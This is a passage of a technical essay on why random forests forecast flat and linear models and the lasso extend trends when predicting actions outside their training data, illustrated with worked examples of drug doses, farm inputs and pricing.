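# Can learned models forecast actions that have never been tried? Random forests, linear models and the world models of AI agents

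## Forecasting an action that has not been tried

An outcome model is a learned model that forecasts the result of an action in given circumstances. A bakery can use one to forecast how many loaves it will sell at a certain price, and a hospital can use one to forecast how a patient will respond to a drug. The model learns from records of what people did before and what followed. Usually the action being considered is much like those in the records, but sometimes it is one that nobody has taken, such as charging a higher price than the bakery ever has. Beyond the range of its data, a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, gives a flat forecast, while a linear model continues its trend. Which forecast is more accurate depends on facts that are not in the records.

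### What a regression model learns

Regression methods learn to forecast a number from a set of inputs. Each row of the training table records the circumstances of one occasion (say, a patient's age and weight), the action (the dose) and the outcome. The method looks for a function of the circumstances and action whose values are close to the recorded outcomes. This function estimates the conditional expectation E(Y | X = x), the average outcome Y among cases whose inputs X have the values x. To forecast the outcome of a candidate action, a user enters that action and the present circumstances into the function.

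If many rows match the question exactly, the average of their outcomes is an answer, and no function is needed. The political scientists King and Zeng (2006) call this model-free inference in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*. Exact matches are rare in practice, so the answer also depends on the shape of the function, and more so the farther the question lies from the rows.

Suppose a clinic has tried doses 1 to 10 of a drug on patients who were alike, and the outcome was always exactly twice the dose. Because the patients were alike, there is no confounding (a common cause of the dose and the outcome). The clinic now wants to forecast the outcome of dose 15.

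| Dose | Recorded outcome | If the trend continues | If the effect levels off at dose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 11 | none | 22 | 20 |
| 15 | none | 30 | 20 |

The formula 2 × dose fits all ten records exactly, and so does a formula that gives 2 × dose up to dose 10 and 20 for every higher dose. We therefore can't use the records to choose between them, and more patients at doses 1 to 10 would not help. At dose 15, the first formula gives 30 and the second gives 20. A pharmacologist might have a good reason to prefer one of these numbers, but it would come from knowledge about the drug, not from the table.

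### Training range, support and extrapolation

The training range of an input runs from its lowest to its highest value in the training data, which for the dose is 1 to 10. The support is the region of input combinations in which the training data lie. Prediction inside the support is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation. With a single input and no large gaps in the data, the support and the training range are effectively the same, and dose 15 lies outside both.

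The clinic's table has only ten whole-number doses, so dose 7.5 is also untried. But it has tried doses close by on either side, so anyone who accepts that the outcome changes smoothly will forecast an outcome near 15. Assuming smoothness doesn't settle the outcome at dose 15, because both formulas in the table are continuous. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, state more generally that outside the support, the distribution that produced the data does not determine the conditional expectation. Statisticians say that such a quantity is not identified. Forecasting it requires an added assumption, such as that the relation is a straight line everywhere or repeats periodically, or a known mechanism such as a physical law. Many methods have such an assumption built in. Tree ensembles, as Pfister and Bühlmann note, assume that the relation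 is constant outside the support.

King and Zeng proved a limit on how much two models' forecasts can differ. If the models agree at some point in the data, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂ respectively in size, then at a distance D from that point their forecasts differ by at most (L₁ + L₂) × D. In the dose example, both formulas agree at dose 10 and neither is ever steeper than 2, so the limit is (2 + 2) × 1 = 4 at dose 11 and 20 at dose 15. The actual gap at dose 15 is 10. The limit is twice as large because it also allows for a drug that becomes harmful above dose 10, with the outcome falling to 10 by dose 15. Two models may still agree far from the data, but the largest possible disagreement grows with distance.

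A confidence interval for a regression forecast widens away from the data, but King and Zeng point out that it is calculated as if the model's form were correct, so it leaves out any uncertainty about that form. The dose table is an extreme case because its ten records lie exactly on a line. The standard formula computes the interval from the scatter around the line, so at dose 15 it gives a forecast of 30 with an interval of zero width.

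### Inside both ranges and outside the support

With two or more inputs, an action can fall outside the support even when each input is within its training range, so checking the inputs one at a time is not enough. Suppose a farmer has always raised water and fertilizer together. Dry plots got 10 millimetres of water a week and 10 kilograms of fertilizer, the wettest got 50 of each, and the others fell in between with the two numbers roughly equal. On a chart of water against fertilizer, these records form a narrow band along the diagonal. The farmer now considers 50 kilograms of fertilizer with 10 millimetres of water. Both numbers are within their training ranges, but the combination is in an empty corner of the chart, far from the band.

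*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes the same geometry in a common method for measuring how much an input matters. The analyst shuffles one column of the table and measures how much the forecasts worsen. If two inputs rise and fall together, the real data lie near the diagonal of a square, but the shuffled rows fill the whole square, so a random forest has to extrapolate in the corners away from the diagonal. The analyst may not notice, because each shuffled value, taken alone, appears in the real data.

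*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) tests a random forest in such a gap using simulated data. The 1,000 training points had two inputs, each between −1 and 1, but no point had both inputs positive. The outcome was ten times the square of the first input, plus 1 whenever the second was not negative, plus a little noise. Where both inputs were positive, the forest's forecasts rose roughly with the square of the first input, much as they did where there were data. This matches the formula used to generate the data. If the two inputs had interacted only when both were positive, the training data would have looked the same and the forecasts would have been wrong.

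The same layout shows the difference between defining extrapolation by the convex hull and defining it by the support. King and Zeng use the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data (for two inputs, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points). They chose it because, with more than a few inputs, the support is very hard to estimate from a sample, whereas a computer can quickly check whether a point lies in the hull. A point outside the hull always warrants caution, but a point inside may still be far from any record because the hull can include gaps. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the point (0.4, 0.4) lies inside both training ranges and inside the hull but has no data around it, so a forecast there is extrapolation under the support definition.

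### Three kinds of novel action

For forecasting, an action is novel when it takes the model outside the support of its training data. This can happen in three ways.

The simplest kind of untried action is a new amount of something already tried, usually a larger amount. For example, a baker who has sold loaves at prices from 2 to 4 dollars might wonder what would happen at 6 dollars. Dose 15 is another example. King and Zeng give a more extreme case. If a linear model estimates that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, it also implies that 50 more years would add $50,000. Nothing in the model's output shows where its forecasts stop being supported by data.

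An action can also be new because it combines known levers in a way nobody has tried. A café has stayed open late, but only in summer, and has offered a discount, but only in winter, so it has no record of a late evening with a discount. Such gaps are hard to avoid when there are many levers, since ten yes-or-no choices make 1,024 combinations and 300 records can cover at most 300 of them. The circumstances are also part of the combination. King and Zeng asked what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996. The data included many autocracies, but none similar enough to Canada in other respects, and the question fell outside the convex hull. The same question about Poland in 1990 fell inside it. They then switched the regime in 5,814 yearly country records, turning full democracies into autocracies and autocracies into full democracies. Only 28.4% of the altered records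 lay within the hull. Political scientists had been estimating the effects of democracy from similar data for years, so much of that work presumably relied on extrapolation without the researchers knowing it.

An action that has never been tried is the hardest to forecast. Suppose a café that has never delivered food is considering it. If its table has a column for delivery, every entry is "no", so the training data cover only one value. The past records would be the same whether delivery would double sales or halve them. If there is no such column, the model returns the same forecast with or without delivery. The café's owner can sometimes get around this by describing delivery in terms of a factor that has already varied. For example, if the records show how sales depend on distance, the owner can treat delivery as a shorter walk for the customer. This assumes that customers see a delivery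 and a short walk as much the same thing.

### The models, and how tree ensembles now stand

A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dose exceeds 7, to sort cases into end regions called leaves. It gives every case in a leaf the same forecast, normally the average outcome of the training rows in that leaf. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest averages their forecasts, while gradient boosting adds them up, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and sums the results. In a one-input demonstration in *Extrapolation is tough for trees!* (freerangestats.info, 2016), forecasts from both kinds of ensemble stayed near the highest outcome in the training data once the input passed its training range, while those from linear regression continued upward. A world model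 is an outcome model that an agent, such as a robot or a software assistant, runs forward step by step to compare possible actions. It forecasts the next state from the current state and a candidate action, then uses that forecast and a further action to forecast the state after that. People also use the term loosely for models that predict video without any action as an input, as Zhu (2026) warns in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, and those models cannot by themselves compare actions.

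Most records of actions and outcomes are tables, and tree ensembles have long been the usual choice for tabular data. A tree uses only the order of the values in a column, so it does not matter whether income is in dollars or thousands of dollars. It also finds thresholds and interactions that users would have to add to a linear model by hand. Boosted trees were the strongest general method for many years.

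They no longer hold first place, which has gone to pretrained tabular models. These are neural networks that have learned from huge numbers of artificial tables and forecast for a new table by reading its rows, without further training. In mid-2025 the benchmark paper *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that neural networks performed similarly to boosted trees or better, as did pretrained models on small datasets. A year later *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a harder benchmark of 142 datasets. Pretrained models did significantly better than every rival on half of them. They lost to tuned trees and ordinary neural networks on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the test cases come from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Several of the paper's authors also develop pretrained models, which makes the unfavourable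 results more believable.

Newer pretrained models now lead that ranking. Prior Labs' report on its own model, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranks the model first overall on BeyondArena, though tuned neural networks kept their lead on grouped, temporal and very large data. The best recent result for trees is in *Beyond Foundation Models* (Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko, 2026), which found better settings for a boosted-tree ensemble. The ensemble ranked 7th of 58 methods, behind six pretrained models. It also beat Kumo-Tabular, one of the leading pretrained families, on grouped, temporal and large data, and took about 4 milliseconds for a single forecast, compared with 81 or more for Kumo-Tabular. Plain random forests rank much lower. TabArena fixes the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000 points, while the model described in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) came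 11th with 1,676.

These rankings mostly measure interpolation. All 51 TabArena datasets and 103 of the 142 in BeyondArena use a random split, which draws the test rows from the same pool as the training rows. The grouped and temporal datasets are a harder test because the circumstances change, as with an unfamiliar hospital or a later month, but the people in the records may well have kept choosing among the same actions.

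## Why a random forest's forecast goes flat

In the dose example, the clinic has tried doses 1 to 10 and wants a forecast for dose 15. A random forest trained on the clinic's table gives dose 15 the same forecast as dose 10, and it would give dose 1,000 that forecast too. The forecasts would still match with more patients at doses 1 to 10 or with more trees, because of how the method builds each tree.

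### How a tree divides the records

Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), introduced the method, and Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, set out the algorithm in full. It builds each tree in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the training rows. The usual way is to draw as many rows as the table has, putting each one back before the next draw, so some rows appear several times and others not at all.
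2. Start with one cell that contains the whole sample. Pick some of the inputs at random, try every threshold on each of them, and split the cell at the threshold that most reduces the variance of the outcomes.
3. Split each new cell in the same way, and stop when a cell has too few rows.
4. Store the mean outcome of each final cell, or leaf.

A new case falls into one leaf in each tree, and the forest's forecast is the average of the means stored in those leaves. The randomForest package for the programming language R grows 500 trees by default.

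A single tree for the clinic can be built by hand from all ten records. The outcomes run from 2 to 20, with a mean of 11 and a variance of 33. The algorithm tries thresholds halfway between neighbouring doses and chooses the one that minimises the average squared distance between each outcome and the mean of its side. A split at 5.5 gives the two sides means of 6 and 16 and reduces that average to 8. Every other threshold leaves it at 9 or more, so the first split is at 5.5.

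Among doses 6 to 10, thresholds of 7.5 and 8.5 are equally good, and there is a similar tie among doses 1 to 5. Suppose we take the higher threshold each time. In his experiments, Breiman did not split cells with fewer than five rows. If we follow that rule, the tree is now finished.

| Leaf | Doses in the leaf | Their outcomes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 or less | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
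| Above 3.5, up to 5.5 | 4, 5 | 8, 10 | 9 |
| Above 5.5, up to 8.5 | 6, 7, 8 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| Above 8.5 | 9, 10 | 18, 20 | 19 |

The last leaf has a lower edge at 8.5 but no upper edge. Doses 10 and 15 are both above 8.5, so the tree forecasts 19 for each, and no gain from moving from dose 10 to dose 15. If the trend in the records continues, the real gain is 10.

The algorithm cannot put a threshold above dose 10, because one side of the split would have no records. The highest possible threshold is 9.5, halfway between the two highest doses, so every tree's forecast is constant above it. Each tree's forecast is also constant below its lowest threshold. For example, the hand-built tree forecasts an outcome of 4 for dose 0, which is no treatment.

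The forecast can go flat well before the data end. In the demonstration at freerangestats.info, the inputs ran from about 1 to 100 and the outcome was 3 + 0.3 × input, plus noise. The last leaf of a single tree began at an input of 84, and the tree forecast 31 for every input above that. At an input of 150, the formula gives 48 before noise.

### A weighted average of past outcomes

A forest's forecast can also be written as one formula, which makes its limits easier to prove. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, gives every training row a weight that depends on the new case x. In a single tree, a row's weight is 1 divided by the number of rows in the leaf if it shares a leaf with x, and 0 if it doesn't. (A row that the sample contains twice counts twice.) The row's weight in the forest, wᵢ(x), is the average of its weights in all the trees. If the recorded outcomes are Y₁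 to Yₙ, then:

forecast(x) = w₁(x)Y₁ + w₂(x)Y₂ + … + wₙ(x)Yₙ

No weight is negative, and the weights sum to one. For dose 15, the hand-built tree gives doses 9 and 10 a weight of one half each, so the forecast is ½ × 18 + ½ × 20 = 19.

Two facts follow from the formula. First, the forecast never leaves the range of observed outcomes. If we replace every outcome in the sum with the highest one, the sum can only rise or stay the same. Because the weights sum to one, the new sum equals the highest outcome, so the forecast cannot exceed it. The same argument with the lowest outcome gives the lower bound. *When can a random forest perform terribly?*, a short piece on sebastianraschka.com, gives an example in which the heaviest person in the training data weighs 180 pounds and is 6 feet tall. The forest's forecast for someone 7 feet tall is then at most 180 pounds.

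The weights also stop changing once the dose passes the last threshold, 9.5. The dose affects the weights only through the leaf it falls into, and the leaf depends only on which thresholds the dose exceeds. Every dose above 9.5 exceeds all of them, so the forecast is constant from there on. The bound alone would allow the forecast to move up and down between 2 and 20 as the dose increased.

Finer leaves do not help much. Suppose the clinic uses a very large forest and splits every tree until each leaf contains a single dose. About 35% of the random samples will leave out dose 10, so the top leaf in those trees will contain dose 9 or lower. The forecast for dose 15 then puts about 65% of the weight on dose 10, 24% on dose 9, 8% on dose 8 and 3% on lower doses. The result is 19.0, almost the same as the hand-built tree's forecast and still below the 20 that the clinic recorded at dose 10.

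One response is to avoid using a forest for such cases. *A machine learning approach to estimating HI deficiency in galaxies* (2026), which uses a forest of 300 trees, limits the model to galaxies whose physical properties fall within the range of the training set.

### Boosted trees are also flat, but they can go higher

A random forest fits each tree to the recorded outcomes, independently of the other trees. Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence (Ghosal and Hooker, 2021, *Generalised Boosted Forests*). The simplest version starts by forecasting the mean of all the outcomes. It then fits a tree to the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the forecast so far, adds that tree's output to the forecast, and repeats with the new residuals. Each tree is constant beyond its last threshold, so their sum is too, and a boosted model of the clinic's records would also forecast no gain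 from dose 10 to dose 15.

But the sum does not have to stay within the range of observed outcomes. Suppose a shop has two levers, each either off (0) or on (1), and has recorded three outcomes. The outcome was 0 with both levers off (0,0), and 1 with only the first on (1,0) or only the second on (0,1). A forest's forecast for having both on (1,1), which the shop has never tried, is a weighted average of 0, 1 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1.

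Suppose we now boost trees that have one split each, adding each tree's output in full. The starting forecast is the mean, 2/3, which leaves residuals of −2/3 at (0,0) and 1/3 at the other two points. The first tree splits on the first lever, which puts (1,0) alone on one side with a residual of 1/3. The point (1,1) falls on the same side, so its forecast rises by 1/3 to 1. The next tree splits on the second lever and adds 1/2, which raises the forecast to 3/2.

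| Trees added | Forecast at (1,1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 |

The forecast approaches 2, twice the highest recorded outcome. In the limit, it equals the outcome at (1,0) plus the outcome at (0,1) minus the outcome at (0,0). These weights, 1, 1 and −1, also sum to one, but one of them is negative, so the proof of the bound does not apply.

Whether 2 is a better forecast than 1 depends on how the levers interact, which the three records don't show. A tree with one split uses only one lever, so a sum of such trees always adds the two levers' effects. If the shop allows two splits per tree, the first tree can fit all three records exactly, and the forecast for (1,1) is then 1. People usually choose the number of splits by testing accuracy on held-out rows similar to the training rows, but here that choice also determines the forecast for an untried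 combination.

### Other inputs, and gaps inside the range

With several inputs, the forecast can go flat at more than one level. Suppose the clinic also treats children, and in their records the outcome is four times the dose. A tree that splits on age and then divides the doses as before has a last leaf for each group, so above dose 8.5 its forecast stays at 19 for adults and 38 for children. For a forest trained on Boston house prices, Goldstein and colleagues drew a curve for each district showing how the forecast price changes with the age of its homes. The forecasts tended to rise with age in districts where homes had many rooms and to fall where they had few. Beyond the oldest age in the data, each curve would stay at the level it had reached.

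In a gap between records, the forecast stays flat and then jumps. Suppose the clinic had tried only doses 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10, and again splits each tree until every leaf contains one dose. Any tree whose sample includes both dose 3 and dose 8 separates them at 5.5. It forecasts 6 for dose 5 and 16 for dose 6, whereas the straight line gives 10 and 12. Averaging the trees softens the jump a little, because trees whose samples lack dose 3 or dose 8 have their threshold elsewhere. Numata and Tanaka (2020), in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees*, point out that where data are sparse, the thresholds of many trees can still fall at the same midpoint. Their method smooths the jump by drawing each threshold at random from around the midpoint. *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025) instead averages the forecast over inputs near the one being forecast. Far beyond the last threshold, this makes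 almost no difference, because the nearby inputs are almost all in the same outer leaf.

Steps can also make forecasts wrong for small changes to an action that the clinic has already tried. The hand-built tree forecasts a gain of 5 from dose 8 to dose 9 and none from dose 9 to dose 10, but the recorded gain is 2 in both cases. A forest with many trees has smaller steps, but someone comparing two similar actions should still check whether a threshold falls between them.

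Every leaf contains at least one training row, so a leaf that covers part of an empty corner, like the one on the farmer's chart, must also cover part of a neighbouring region that has data. The forecast for the corner comes from that region. This probably explains why a forest's forecasts kept rising in the simulation, even in a quarter of the chart with no records. Many of the leaves there would have extended into the neighbouring quarter, where the outcomes did rise.

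A forecast can also be nearly flat for reasons largely unrelated to the outer leaves. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) trained models on the annual fuel use of cargo ships, then used them to forecast fuel use with the ships' speeds at sea changed by −20% to +10%. In the standard engineering formula, engine power rises with the cube of speed. The machine-learning models forecast total fuel use in a later year to within a few percent, but for dry bulk carriers they forecast almost no change in fuel use when speed changed.

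To find out whether the trees were responsible, the researchers retrained the models with fuel use calculated from the engineering formula instead of the reported values. The forest now followed the formula fairly closely. Gradient boosting departed from it most, towards the ends of the range of speed changes. The outer leaves therefore explain only a modest part of the flat response. Measurement error of a plausible size didn't explain it either, and a regression built from the formula's terms also lost most of the response when its coefficients were fitted to the data. The benchmark is a formula, not a measured effect of slowing ships down, and Kasahara and colleagues leave open whether the formula or the data are closer to the truth. The difference matters a great deal for policy because, when they priced fuel, carbon and time at sea, models with the formula's response predicted a gain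 from slowing down by 5% or 10%, and models with a flat response predicted a loss.

### Why the trees agree far from the data

Along a single input, every tree's forecast is constant beyond the last threshold, so the spread of forecasts across a forest's hundreds of trees is constant there too. This limits its use as a measure of uncertainty, because it doesn't keep growing as an action moves further from anything in the records. In the clinic's forest with one dose per leaf, the standard deviation of the trees' forecasts is about 1.3 at dose 5 and 1.6 at dose 10, and it is still 1.6 at doses 15 and 1,500. The spread comes from differences in which rows each sample included. Since all the samples come from the same ten records, it doesn't measure uncertainty about doses that none of those records contain.

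Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2015), in *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters*, tested this with a two-input problem and forests of 25 trees. They made forecasts for two sets of points outside the training data, one farther away than the other. The random forest's spread remained quite low there. Their own method, the Mondrian forest, makes splits only within the range of the rows in each cell. The farther a new case lies outside that range, the more likely it is to branch off before it reaches a leaf. If it does, its forecast comes from a broader and less certain average. The Mondrian forest's stated uncertainty rose smoothly with distance. Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh also note that the forecasts of any forest with constant leaves stay between the lowest and highest observed outcomes, so their method improves the uncertainty estimate but its forecasts still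 go flat. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) changes the forecast as well, by gradually replacing the leaf's mean with a smooth model as a case moves away from the leaf's data.

Making the trees more random does not reliably reduce overconfidence. In the same two-input test, extremely randomized trees, which choose their thresholds partly at random, were less overconfident than the random forest in the empty regions, though their spread changed unevenly. On a dataset of flight delays, they were more overconfident than the random forest. With 700,000 training flights, intervals that should have contained 90% of the actual delays contained 72% for the extremely randomized trees and 83% for the random forest.

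Meinshausen's method uses the forest's weights to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the mean, so it can give an interval for each forecast. But the weights for dose 15 and dose 10 are the same, so the intervals are also the same and don't widen with distance. Meinshausen says the method can detect an unusual outcome for given inputs but cannot detect unusual inputs.

Comparing the forest with a different kind of model is more informative. *Forecasting Land Art Under Climate Scenarios* (2026) fits a forest and a linear regression to 14 measures of complexity, using yearly climate data from 1984 to 2025. The paper treats divergence between the two forecasts as a sign that a climate scenario lies outside the support of the historical data. Divergence is a useful warning, but I would put less weight on agreement than the paper does, because a linear model with a slope close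 to zero will give forecasts close to the forest's at almost any distance from the historical data.

### When a flat forecast is right

scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to trees in a widely used machine-learning library, lists poor extrapolation among their disadvantages. Grisel (2018), in *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor?*, a reply on the library's mailing list, argues that it can be a benefit for some tasks. A model that does not extrapolate won't forecast a negative age, a fraction above 100% or a rating of six stars out of five. A linear model can produce all of these if the inputs go far enough.

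Many effects also level off. If the drug stops gaining strength at dose 10, the true outcome at dose 15 is 20, so the hand-built tree's forecast of 19 misses by 1. Continuing the straight line gives 30, which misses by 10. If the trend continues, the line is exactly right and the tree misses by 11. On this table, the two mistakes are therefore about the same size, and both grow as the dose rises. At dose 100, the line would miss by 180 if the effect levels off, and the tree would miss by 181 if it doesn't.

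The best general argument for the forest is that its error is limited whenever the true outcome stays within the range already observed. Both the forecast and the true outcome are then between 2 and 20, so they can't differ by more than 18, however large the dose. A linear model's error has no such limit. This is an advantage for the forest when there is good reason to think that outcomes have a floor and a ceiling, and that the records come close to both.

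A flat forecast can still lead to a reckless decision. A bakery that has charged from 2 to 4 dollars a loaf could train a forest to forecast how many loaves it will sell. The forest would forecast the same sales at 6 or 60 dollars as at 4, so the revenue forecast, price times loaves, would rise without limit as the price rises. An owner who set the price by that forecast would choose the highest price the software allowed.

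The level of the plateau also depends on which doses the clinic happened to record. If the clinic had stopped at dose 5, the same splitting rule would put doses 4 and 5 in the last leaf, and the forecast for dose 15 would be 9 instead of 19, even though the drug would be the same. A forest's forecast levels off where the data end, so it is right about a saturating effect only if the clinic kept raising the dose until the effect had nearly stopped increasing.

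## How linear models and the lasso extend a trend

A linear model applies the same slope at every dose, so it continues the clinic's trend and forecasts 30 for dose 15, where the hand-built tree forecasts 19.

### The least-squares forecast

With one input x, a linear model forecasts b₀ + b₁x. Least squares picks the two numbers that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the recorded outcomes and the forecasts. If x̄ is the mean dose and ȳ the mean outcome, the solution is:

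b₁ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

b₀ = ȳ − b₁x̄

For the clinic, x̄ is 5.5 and ȳ is 11. The numerator is 165 and the denominator is 82.5, so b₁ is 2 and b₀ is 0. We can also write the forecast as ȳ + b₁(x − x̄), which starts from the average record and moves along the slope. For dose 15, this gives 11 + 2 × 9.5 = 30.

Like a forest's forecast, the line's forecast is a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes, with weights that sum to one, but some of the weights can be negative. For dose 15, the outcome at dose 10 has a weight of 0.62 and the outcome at dose 1 has a weight of −0.42. A higher outcome at dose 1 would make the line less steep and so lower the forecast for dose 15. As with boosted trees, negative weights let the forecast exceed every recorded outcome.

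### Uncertainty about the line, and about a bend

Real outcomes are noisy. Suppose each patient's outcome is a point on a true straight line plus independent noise with variance σ². *Statistical Inference*, a set of lecture notes (*Statistical Inference*, 2016), derives the variance of the fitted mean at a new dose x*:

variance = σ² × (1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The first term is uncertainty about the height of the line, and the second is uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the farther x* is from the average dose. In the clinic's table, the variance is 0.1σ² at dose 5.5, 0.345σ² at dose 10 and 1.19σ² at dose 15. A forecast for one patient at dose 15, rather than for the average patient, also includes that patient's own noise, which brings the variance to 2.19σ².

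Statisticians call the expression in brackets the leverage of the new point. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (2022) flags a point if its leverage exceeds a chosen multiple of the highest leverage in the training data. Doses 1 and 10 have the highest leverage in the table, and dose 15 has about three and a half times the leverage of either.

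The variance formula, like the confidence intervals that King and Zeng discuss, assumes that the true relationship is a straight line. If σ is 1, the standard error at dose 15 is about 1.1, or 0.11 with 100 patients at each dose. If the drug's effect levels off at dose 10, the forecast is too high by 10 in both cases.

The best data for estimating a slope can be useless for detecting a curve. If the clinic gave five patients dose 1 and five patients dose 10, the variance at dose 15 would fall from 1.19σ² to 0.55σ². According to the lecture notes, this design is best for anyone certain that the relation is linear, but researchers almost never use it because they are rarely certain and data from only two doses could never reveal a curve.

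If the relation bends, the slope of the fitted line depends on which doses the clinic tried. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about any curved relation. For the drug that levels off at dose 10, a line fitted to doses 1 to 10 has a slope of 2, a line fitted to doses 1 to 20 has a slope of 0.92, and a line fitted to doses 11 to 20 is flat.

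### Why curved terms make extrapolation worse

An analyst who suspects that the trend is curved might add the square of the dose as a second input, and perhaps the cube as a third. Least squares works as before, and the fitted line can now bend to follow the records. But each added term makes the forecast beyond the data much less certain, even if the true relation has exactly that form. The table gives the variance of the fitted mean as a multiple of σ².

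| Highest power of the dose | Dose 5.5 | Dose 10 | Dose 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 181 |

At dose 10, the cubic's variance is a little over twice the line's. At dose 15, it is about 150 times the line's, and the cubic's standard error is more than 13 if σ is 1.

This happens because a mistake in a curved term is hard to see inside the training range and grows quickly outside it. Suppose σ is 1 and noise shifts the coefficient of the squared term by one standard error, which is 0.044. After the rest of the curve adjusts, the fitted values at doses 1 to 10 change by at most about 0.5, which is less than the noise in a single record, but the forecast for dose 15 changes by 3.6.

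*Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) attributes the instability of polynomial extrapolation to a noise term that grows exponentially. It proposes a least-squares fit with a degree much lower than the number of samples. *Machine Learning in Least-Squares Monte Carlo Proxy Modeling of Life Insurance Companies* (2019) uses 25,000 fitting points, enough to rule out the oscillations that high-degree polynomials can show near the ends of the data, but it still warns that high-degree terms can increase the error in scenarios beyond the fitted region.

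### How the lasso shrinks a slope

With many inputs, least squares gives nearly all of them some weight, including those that matter only by accident. The lasso adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and minimises:

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The first part is half the average squared error. The second is the penalty, whose strength λ the analyst usually chooses by cross-validation, which measures accuracy on held-out rows. The popular R package glmnet averages the squared error over the n rows, as *Data-driven configuration tuning of glmnet for balancing accuracy and computational efficiency* (2026) sets out. *Pathwise coordinate optimization* (Friedman, Hastie and colleagues, 2007) uses the sum instead, so with ten rows λ must be ten times as large to produce the same shrinkage.

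For the clinic, with the dose in its original units, the first part equals ½ × 8.25 × (b₁ − 2)², where 8.25 is the variance of the dose. It is zero at the least-squares slope of 2. For a positive slope, the derivative of the whole expression is 8.25(b₁ − 2) + λ. Setting it to zero gives:

b₁ = 2 − λ/8.25

This holds until λ reaches 16.5. From there on the derivative is positive for every positive slope, so the minimum is at zero and the lasso removes the dose from the model. More generally, if c is the covariance of an input with the outcome and v is the input's variance, the rule is:

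b = sign(c) × max(|c| − λ, 0) / v

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. It gives every coefficient directly if the inputs are uncorrelated. For correlated inputs, the algorithm described by Friedman and colleagues applies the rule to one coefficient at a time, holding the others fixed, and cycles through the coefficients until they stop changing.

| Penalty λ | Slope | Forecast at dose 10 | Forecast at dose 15 |
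|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 3.3 | 1.6 | 18.2 | 26.2 |
| 8.25 | 1 | 15.5 | 20.5 |
| 16.5 or more | 0 | 11 | 11 |

If the trend continues, the lasso understates the gain from raising the dose. With a penalty of 3.3, it predicts that moving from dose 10 to dose 15 adds 8, but the true gain is 10. The forecast's shortfall grows with the dose, from 1.8 at dose 10 to 3.8 at dose 15 and 37.8 at dose 100.

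If the effect levels off at 20, shrinkage helps, and a penalty of 8.25 gives almost the right answer at dose 15. That accuracy would be luck, because cross-validation chooses the penalty using only held-out patients at doses 1 to 10.

### Levers that barely moved

The thresholding rule removes an input when its absolute covariance with the outcome is no greater than λ. With a single input, that covariance is the least-squares slope times the input's variance, so the rule can remove an input with a strong effect if it varied little in the data. Suppose the clinic had given only doses 5 and 6, each to half of its patients. The slope would still be 2, but the variance of the dose would be 0.25 and the covariance 0.5. The same penalty of 3.3 would now remove the dose, and the forecast would be 11 for every dose. A forest's forecasts would also be flat above dose 6, but its forecast for dose 15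 could reach 12, the outcome recorded at dose 6.

Analysts usually divide each input by its standard deviation before fitting a lasso, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the units. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, study inputs that are either on or off. If a lever was on in a fraction q of the records, its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). When the levers are uncorrelated and there is no noise, their formula implies that the lasso reduces a positive effect by λ divided by that standard deviation, stopping at zero.

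Suppose a shop has two such levers, and each really adds 10 sales a day. The shop used the first on half of all days and the second on one day in a hundred. With a penalty of 1, the lasso estimates that the first lever adds 8 sales a day and the second adds none. A manager who ranked the levers by these estimates would keep choosing the one the shop already uses often.

Larsson and Wallin show that dividing on/off inputs by their variance instead stops the shrinkage from depending on how often the lever was on, but makes the estimates noisier. Someone who already knows which lever they plan to change can also leave it out of the penalty. The estimate is then no longer pulled directly towards zero, but it will be very uncertain if the lever moved only a few times.

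### When a proxy replaces the lever

The lasso can also keep the wrong input. Suppose that, on the farm where water and fertilizer always rose together, fertilizer has no effect and the yield is 4 times the millimetres of water. Because the two columns are nearly equal, 4 × fertilizer fits the records almost as well as 4 × water, and its penalty is the same. Small chance differences in the data can decide which one the lasso keeps.

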